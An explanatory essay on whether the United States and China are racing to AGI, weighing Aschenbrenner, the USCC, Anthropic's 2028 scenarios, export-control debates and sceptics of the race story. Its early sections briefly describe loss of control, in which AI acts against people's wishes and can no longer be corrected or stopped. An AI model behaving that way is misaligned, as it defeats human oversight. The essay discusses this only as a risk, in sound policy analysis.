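# Is there a United States–China AI race? The evidence behind a premise of AI risk arguments

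## What the race premise says and where risk arguments use it

Politicians, executives and researchers often describe the United States and China, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, as running a race. This description rests on the race premise, the claim that each country is hurrying toward the most powerful AI because the other is. American officials tend to take it for granted. The White House wrote in its introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's AI strategy, that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. Kulacki (2025), a critic of the popular version, summarizes it in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* as the belief that the winner will build a "super" intelligence and dominate the world, so the United States must win, whatever that takes.

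Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it "far from clear" that the United States and China are already racing. Whether they are matters beyond diplomacy because many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI (roughly, the risk of a hundred million deaths or something comparably bad) rely on the premise that they are. Some people use it to argue that a catastrophe is likely, and others to argue that the United States must not slow down to prevent one.

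### Basic terms

The goal of the supposed race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, sets a much lower bar. He says in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that one could argue a form of AGI already exists. The Chinese term for AGI is itself ambiguous because it also suggests merely "general-purpose AI".

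Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump also made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI in general (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), though some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American official who talks about leading in "super intelligence" may therefore mean only AI like today's chatbots.

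A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals lastingly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in a 2014 book for an edge sufficient for complete world domination. The argument that AGI could provide such a lead is that if machines can do most work, including scientific and military research, the country that controls them could pull far ahead economically and then turn its wealth into military power. Such machines could also do AI research. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, and this possibility is the main reason anyone thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

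A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date, so it leaves the frontier once much better ones appear. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are US rules that restrict which AI chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China, in order to limit Chinese compute.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released such models, while Anthropic, an American developer, keeps its models closed and sells access to them. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and releasing an open one to handing over the recipe. Edelman also points out that the recipe is often incomplete,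 because many developers publish the parameters but not the training data.

A few dates help with orientation:

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which English readers can find in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
- October 2022: the United States imposes sweeping export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools.
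- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, with the race against China as its frame, as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted.
- May, September and November 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, a series that Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, recounts.

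Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the earliest of these dates. The Washington meeting, by contrast, produced an agreement on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Two arguments that need a race

People who fear losing control of AI and people who fear losing to China can both start from the race premise, and they draw opposite advice from it. The argument from lost control, in the form that Rendall and colleagues give it, goes roughly like this:

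1. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.
2. The United States and China are each hurrying to get there before the other. *Here the race premise enters.*
3. Each side therefore trades safety for speed. It spends less time and money on alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. It also keeps more secrets, cooperates less with the other side and loosens the restraints on its systems.
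4. The system that wins is then more likely to cause a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI that acts against their wishes.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of the core of this reasoning in 2016. The stakes make the reasoning persuasive, because a developer that expects disaster from coming second will accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

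The opposite argument treats slowing down as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject it, identify four assumptions underneath. With the usual American conclusion added, the steps are these:

1. AGI, or something similarly powerful, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. National security depends on who gets that advantage, and an authoritarian China might use it to entrench its rule over everyone else.
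4. China is racing to AGI or is likely to. *Here the race premise enters.*
5. So the United States must not slow down, and should slow China down where it can.

This argument has had considerable success in Washington. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. OpenAI has opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race. Ryan Hass, the host of the Brookings podcast, observes that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its push for more energy production and limited regulation of AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, summarises the argument as "if 'we' slow down, China won't" and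 dismisses it as a misunderstanding.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the underlying logic as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had held back. The numbers below are their illustrative payoffs, with country A's first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
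| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

With these payoffs, A should race even if its rival is standing still, so it hardly matters whether China is racing. The premise becomes crucial once racing carries dangers of its own. If the risk of losing control lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, A does best by holding back if B holds back and by racing if B races. A's decision then depends on what B is doing and what A believes B is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a similar conclusion. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible. The race premise ought therefore to matter most to people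 who already accept that hurrying is dangerous.

Some writers try to combine the two arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States race to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to get safety right. That plan works only if China is close enough to justify racing but far enough behind to allow a pause. It also requires the United States to be willing to stop, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US administration cares enough about alignment to do so.

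The arguments also reinforce each other, because an official who accepts that slowing down means defeat has the motive for cutting corners that the argument from lost control describes.

### Four claims inside the premise

"China is racing" sounds like one claim, but it bundles together four that could be true or false separately:

1. *Closeness.* Chinese developers are near enough to the American frontier to compete for first place. Chips, spending and model scores bear on this.
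2. *Shared goal.* Chinese developers and the Chinese state want the same thing as the leading US laboratories, namely AGI or superintelligence. The evidence lies in plans, speeches and company statements.
3. *State backing.* The Chinese state is putting its weight behind that particular goal, with money, chips, electricity or favourable rules.
4. *Mutual acceleration.* Each side speeds up because of the other. This is a claim about causes, and it is the hardest to test, because it depends on what each side would have done alone.

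China could be close to the United States in AI without pursuing the same goal. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want AI as a powerful tool, and that they are building up everything from chips to applications. A government with that aim would still want excellent models, but it would have less reason to take risks to be the first to build an AI that could dominate the world.

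A state can also back AI heavily without backing AGI. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* quotes the 2017 plan's goal of bringing Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to a "world-leading level" by 2030. An AGI project would be consistent with that goal, but so would a programme to improve factories and hospitals.

As for mutual acceleration, much of the American hurry may have little to do with China. Chan describes a race among US laboratories to reach AGI first, and says it drives their enormous spending on compute. If that is right, they would be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. Edelman, on the same Brookings podcast, thinks people in the United States mostly use "race" to justify policies after the fact, but that a political and economic imperative in China really does revolve around a race. Competition between the two countries could therefore be speeding up AI development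 in China but not in the United States.

The two risk arguments depend on these claims in different ways. The argument that rivalry erodes safety requires mutual acceleration, but people only need to believe that the rivals are close and share a goal. A government that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will take the same safety shortcuts as one that is right. The argument against slowing down requires the rivals to actually be close and share a goal, because a rival that is several years behind or wants something else leaves time for caution.

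Mutual acceleration also complicates the case against slowing down. If China hurries because the United States does, an American slowdown would remove part of China's reason to hurry. Someone who holds both that China is reacting to the United States and that China would never slow down needs a further claim, such as that Beijing would use the pause to overtake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

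### Race and competition

The United States and China can compete fiercely without racing in the sense that the risk arguments require. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a race has a clearly defined end state. They say "there is no GDP race" because countries try to grow faster than one another, but there is no finish line. They think a decisive strategic advantage could serve as one and are unsure what else could. AGI alone makes a poor finish line because people disagree about what counts as AGI and, as Edelman points out, no announcement will mark its arrival.

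American and Chinese developers compete for customers regardless. Edelman reports that companies privately admit to running Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones and the work doesn't require AGI. Chinese developers could win a lot of business this way without any interest in superintelligence, and American developers could win it back the following year.

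Competition for influence works in much the same way, and it seems to be what the US government officially means by a race. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. These gains are a matter of degree, though, because a country can set some standards and not others, and coming second is still valuable.

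Counting how often officials and executives say "race" will not show whether the premise is true. When asked in June 2026 whether an AI race was the right way to frame relations between the two countries, Chan said no. Five weeks later, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) said that the race between the United States and China was arguably bigger than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. These statements do not seriously contradict each other, because people use "race" for any contest in which somebody is ahead.

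Ordinary competition can be unsafe too. Rendall and colleagues say that market competition, like an arms race, could lead programmers to loosen restraints on AI, and a company that wants to launch before a cheaper rival has an obvious reason to shorten its tests. But waiting is riskier in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because a developer who waits might never get another chance, whereas in a market it would lose sales. A regulator can also make domestic competitors wait, but no regulator has authority over both countries.

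## The case that China is racing and close behind

Some people accept the race premise without thinking that China is already racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the premise's most influential defenders, presented it as a prediction in 2024. Later versions rely less on China's intentions and more on its developers' capabilities.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he rated the best Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to "wake up" to AGI and then make an extraordinary effort to catch up.

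Aschenbrenner argues that this would matter because superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead beat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If billions of automated researchers compressed decades of weapons development into a few years, he reasons, a country one to three years ahead could have a similar advantage, perhaps even over a nuclear-armed rival.

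Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its technology. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, an American AI chip from 2020. They cost more for the same performance, but chip manufacturing is a small part of the price of a data centre. Electricity would be scarcer than chips, but in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. American laboratories had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he expected Chinese spies to steal the algorithms, or even the parameters of a finished AGI, and China to start its own intelligence explosion with less caution. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

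On this account, the visible success of AI would alert the Party to its importance, through the first automation of software engineering, companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion. Some of this has happened. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. It is less clear that anyone in China has drawn Aschenbrenner's conclusion. In *Trump on superintelligence*, published in November 2026, the blogger jacquesthibs described Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself, but had the impression that Chinese companies believed in AGI and not yet in superintelligence, which the military argument depends on.

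Kannegieter (2024), who reviewed the manuscript, thought its claims about how soon AGI would arrive relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), asked Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and all twelve members voted for the report. Congress would fund the program and let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the necessary supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

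Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters at the time that China was racing towards AGI. Critics searched the nearly 800-page report for evidence of this and found that the commissioners discuss AGI only where they recommend that the United States race for it.

The USCC's chapter on Chinese AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers the 2017 national plan, state funding for chips, a 2024 initiative to spread AI through industry, and military work on autonomous vehicles and decision-making. The commissioners judged that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States led in models, advanced chips and computing power. These findings support the claim that China wants to lead in AI for economic and military reasons, but none of them is evidence of a project to build AGI.

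Critics also found factual errors. The commissioners refer to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5). They define AGI as AI that is as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, and in the same sentence as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The wrong product name suggests that nobody who knew the technology well read the draft closely, though it has no bearing on Beijing's plans. The muddled definition is worse, because Congress could not use it to tell when the programme had succeeded.

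The commissioners received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not print. But neither of the two who defended the recommendation in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) appealed to secret evidence. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said everyone seemed to be headed toward AGI. He had told fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried about being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

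Their defence is stronger than Helberg's claim. A government can hide its intentions and change them quickly, while power stations, chip factories and research teams take years to build. If the United States waited for proof that China wanted AGI, the proof might come too late to be useful, so a prudent rival plans for what China could do. Aschenbrenner reasons the same way, admitting that he does not know the Party's intentions but recommending that the United States assume a full Chinese effort.

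Still, preparing for a Chinese AGI project is not evidence that one exists. No Chinese statement or act of restraint could count against the assumption that it does, since either might be a deception. The assumption also justifies some measures more easily than others. Guarding American laboratories against theft makes sense whatever China intends, but the dangers of rushing a crash programme are worth accepting only if a Chinese effort is fairly likely.

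Secrecy also has limits. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computing cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and no country could probably build that unnoticed. China could more easily hide a decision to pursue AGI or the theft of a finished model. American officials could routinely watch for signs of such activity. In March 2026, however, a requirement that the Pentagon's annual report on China's military assess progress toward AGI was still only a proposal on a list of defence-bill submissions from With Honor (2026).

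### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a fuller version of the case, *2028*, in May 2026. The company competes with cheaper Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. But *2028* is more careful than the Commission's report, and most of its argument does not depend on the Party wanting AGI.

The argument starts from the claim that the political system in which the most capable AI is built will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also expects new AI capabilities to reach armed forces within weeks.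 Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone could fix the flaws.

Anthropic then argues that a close contest is dangerous whoever wins. If Chinese models were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. This is the argument from lost control, but Anthropic uses it as a reason to get further ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead can spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe, but has no time to spare if the two sides are even.

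Anthropic puts the present American lead at only "several months". It says Chinese developers have talent, energy and data but too little compute, and that they stay close through two workarounds. They get access to American chips by smuggling them into China or using them remotely in foreign data centres. They also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of its ability with relatively little compute. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if both routes were closed. The lead would then tend to grow, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce better algorithms, and AI does more and more of this research itself.

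The two scenarios depend on whether Washington acts. In the good one, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules. Anthropic thinks a large lead would also make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and army, and it wins customers in poorer countries with cheap models that run on older chips.

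The figure of 12 to 24 months is the weakest part of this argument. It depends on Chinese developers failing to replace what they lose, and on governments enforcing controls that smugglers have so far evaded. Amodei conceded in the ChinaTalk interview that the whole approach might prove futile. The account of distillation is also hard to reconcile with the fear of being overtaken, because distillation can keep a laboratory close behind the American models it copies but can hardly put it ahead of them. Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese companies might overtake the United States, yet even in its bad scenario their models are still slightly weaker.

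Anthropic is wary of the word "race", which it says "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. A country with less capable models could still gain an overall advantage through adoption and distribution. This contest would not be a race under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which requires a clear end state. Anthropic still writes of a window of opportunity that may soon close, because it expects leads to compound, so that a country that falls behind in 2028 may find it increasingly hard to catch up.

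Anthropic's only claim about China's motives is that the Party is determined to make China the leading AI power. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, offered senators some evidence for this in December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025). He recounted that Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. Chhabra takes this as proof that China is mobilising to catch up and surpass the United States. The remarks do show that Xi minds being behind, but they fit a drive for self-sufficiency in chips and software just as well as a drive for AGI.

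### Starve China of chips, or sell to it?

People who agree that China is a close and dangerous rival disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants to deny China chips. Amodei argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that speeding up leaves it less time for caution. Export controls therefore appeal to people who worry about both AI safety and China. Chhabra called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control, and urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip, out of China.

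Six days later, on 8 December 2025, Trump approved H200 sales to China. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* defended the decision by arguing that America wins the race by dominating the world market. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's "AI czar", had said much the same. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he would call it winning if "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and applications. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reported that he also suggested a number, with American technology providing, say, 80 percent of the world's compute in five years.

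This aim does not settle whether to sell chips to China. In the same remarks, Sacks opposed letting advanced chips go to adversaries. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who says of the race that "the metric is market share", argued for selling them. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he said that American chip sales take revenue from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and so slow its progress. Krishnan was countering Amodei, who had argued that selling the chips is self-defeating for a country that wants market share, because they help improve Chinese models. The two disagree about whether China is hurt more when its chipmakers lack customers or when its model developers lack chips.

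The camps agree on some points. Like the administration, Anthropic wants to promote American AI exports to the rest of the world, and the administration has not given China unrestricted access to American AI technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to this technology, as ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) noted. Anthropic had complained in May that export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

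Sacks and Anthropic disagree more about regulation at home. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which took first place in a public ranking of models for front-end coding. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with proposals such as federal approval of new models, and that this was how to lose the race. Five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed a power of this kind, which would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Both sides treat China's closeness as a problem. Sacks concludes that the United States must limit regulation to stay ahead, while Anthropic concludes that it needs a bigger lead to make room for regulation. How close China is affects both conclusions, and the evidence on this changes quickly. By late November,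 Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was reporting a possible lag of up to nine months.

### Does China have to want AGI?

The versions of the case ask for different things from China:

| Who holds it | What China must be doing | Must China seek AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Able to catch up by building and stealing | Yes, once it "wakes up" |
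| The Commission in 2024 | Advancing fast, perhaps unseen | Yes, or it must be likely enough to plan for |
| Anthropic | Keeping models near the frontier, within the Party's reach | No |
| Sacks and Krishnan | Selling AI that can displace American products | No |

The market-share version assumes the least about China's aims, since a China that cared only about exports would still threaten American dominance. Congress has been moving towards this view. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November 2026, describes open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and compares them to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, similarly warns that open models and China's manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap AI spreads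 quickly through factories, logistics and robotics.

These versions are easier to support, since Chinese companies clearly make good, cheap models and give many of them away. But losing customers to Moonshot would only be a setback for American companies, and dependence on Chinese software would be a security problem. Neither is a reason to accept a serious chance of losing control of AI. Anthropic's version has higher stakes, because the Chinese Communist Party could use near-frontier models for repression and cyberattacks even if China weren't pursuing AGI. Only a rival close to a decisive strategic advantage could make risking a loss of control look sensible, and China could be that rival only if it were pursuing something like AGI or superintelligence.

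Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* is sceptical that China as a whole is in a race to AGI, but it acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. These two companies could become the core of a national project if the Chinese Communist Party chose to back them.

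## The case that the race is a story told mainly in the United States

Most sceptics accept that the United States and China compete over AI but deny that they are racing to AGI. Some argue that China is instead trying to spread AI through its economy. Others argue that the competition has no finish line, whatever either country wants. Still others argue that American companies and officials built up the race story because it served them. Any of these claims could be true without the others. China might have a different goal even if a finish line exists, and a company can profit from a story that is true.

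### A different goal

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out the basic claim in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in 2025. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They add that American companies are racing to AGI, but against each other.

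In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese developers as competing instead on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of limited computing power. Moonshot, for example, trains a model to work with numbers stored in a compact 4-bit format, which saves memory and makes it faster. Adoption means getting people to use Chinese models, mostly by giving them away and charging for support. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones with an assistant that can operate apps to order food.

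Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He sees the AI Plus Initiative, the government's programme for bringing AI into industry and services, as a continuation of that approach. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu likewise argue that AGI distracts American companies while China concentrates on near-term applications, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. This position is unexpected from Schmidt, who chaired a national commission that warned Americans about China's AI plans in 2021.

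Much of this evidence would also fit a country that wanted AGI but lacked the chips. Chan himself says that Chinese companies work on efficiency partly because export controls and tighter budgets make it nearly impossible to match American compute. Efficiency also helps a laboratory pursue AGI, since it can go further with the chips it has. Robots and phone assistants are better evidence of a different goal, because they take up engineers and money that an all-out AGI effort would need. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute and AGI would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and less capital. If scarcity explains their choice, they could choose differently once they had more chips.

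It is also unclear whether China is ahead at diffusion. Richard Gray and Michael Gary, who wrote the CSIS analysis, compare three surveys that point in different directions:

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025: AI use overall (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

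China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States. The surveys do not refute the claim that China's goal is diffusion, because a government can pursue diffusion without leading in it. They do weaken the popular further claim that China is already winning the contest that matters while Americans compete in the wrong one.

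The claim that China is pursuing a different goal is right only if most Chinese money, chips and political attention go to applications, and if the state gives no special support to the AGI ambitions of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a government decision to pool scarce computing power for a few frontier laboratories. Transformer reported in 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to do this. To hold for the next few years, the claim would also have to remain true if China's chip supply improved.

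### No finish line

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argues in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the AI competition, unlike the space race, has no single finish line or victor. The United States and China are competing to build the best models, control chips and data centres, get other countries to adopt their technology and standards, and put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one of these areas does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

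Kahl therefore expects what he calls an asymmetric AI bipolarity. American companies would provide the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and do more to build AI into machines. He thinks Trump's decision to allow H200 sales makes this more likely, because "good enough" chips would help China do both.

Competition with China still has stakes for the United States. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races with China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, to shape the technology the rest of the world uses, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. They describe the American position as precarious everywhere except in the sprint for AGI, where the lead is narrow, and they recommend strict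 export controls. An official could finish the paper more worried about China than before. Chivvis and Kahl (2025), in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, agree that the frontier keeps moving, yet Kahl still describes a race towards some version of AGI.

Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that a country can win a military AI race in a lasting way only by permanently disabling the other side, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. They think officials who mean this by "winning" should say so openly.

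Arbel and Tokson's main reason is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, its competitors often speed up too.

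Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades. One of their examples is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, which has not spread as other technologies have because it depends on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. The example is awkward for their argument because the most advanced AI chips depend on this equipment, so an American lead in compute may last much longer than a lead in algorithms, which may disappear in months. They accept that a sustainable lead might come from chips, data centres and power generation, but they think it would be an ordinary industrial advantage that doesn't justify abandoning regulation, though it would be worth having.

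The argument is weakest if AI can improve itself. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improving AI makes capability double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies normally bring diminishing returns, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will limit the pace. They add that China may have an advantage in electricity. These are reasons to doubt runaway growth, but they do not rule out a burst long enough to matter militarily.

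Sceptics of the race disagree about whether AI could give the leader a decisive, lasting advantage. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry, says in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute that he is sceptical of a decisive strategic advantage but not of AI itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely, but he thinks China isn't racing to reach that point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view on lasting advantage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, his 2025 paper on the race story.

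The claim that there is no finish line holds only if followers keep catching up, even after AI takes over much of AI research. This is a claim about the technology, so Chinese plans and speeches can neither confirm nor refute it. A lead that starts to grow and that followers cannot close by copying would be evidence against it.

### Who has told the story

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* is mainly about the story and the people who promote it. In another passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the idea of a US–China race began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He argues that a race needs two participants, but the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West and don't match how people in China talk about AI. Western advocates, he says, use the story to justify policies that favour AI companies.

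Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that a race narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. At the time, they also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down*, a history of how the technology industry has used the story to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. An accompanying article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, follows the story through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, campaign money and press reports, along with comments from China specialists. Such sources can establish who told the story and what they wanted at the time, but they are much weaker evidence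 of what officials would have done without it.

The lobbying began soon after China's 2017 plan. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, identified the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest proponents of the "AI arms race". In 2021 Schmidt's commission, which had many members from industry, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

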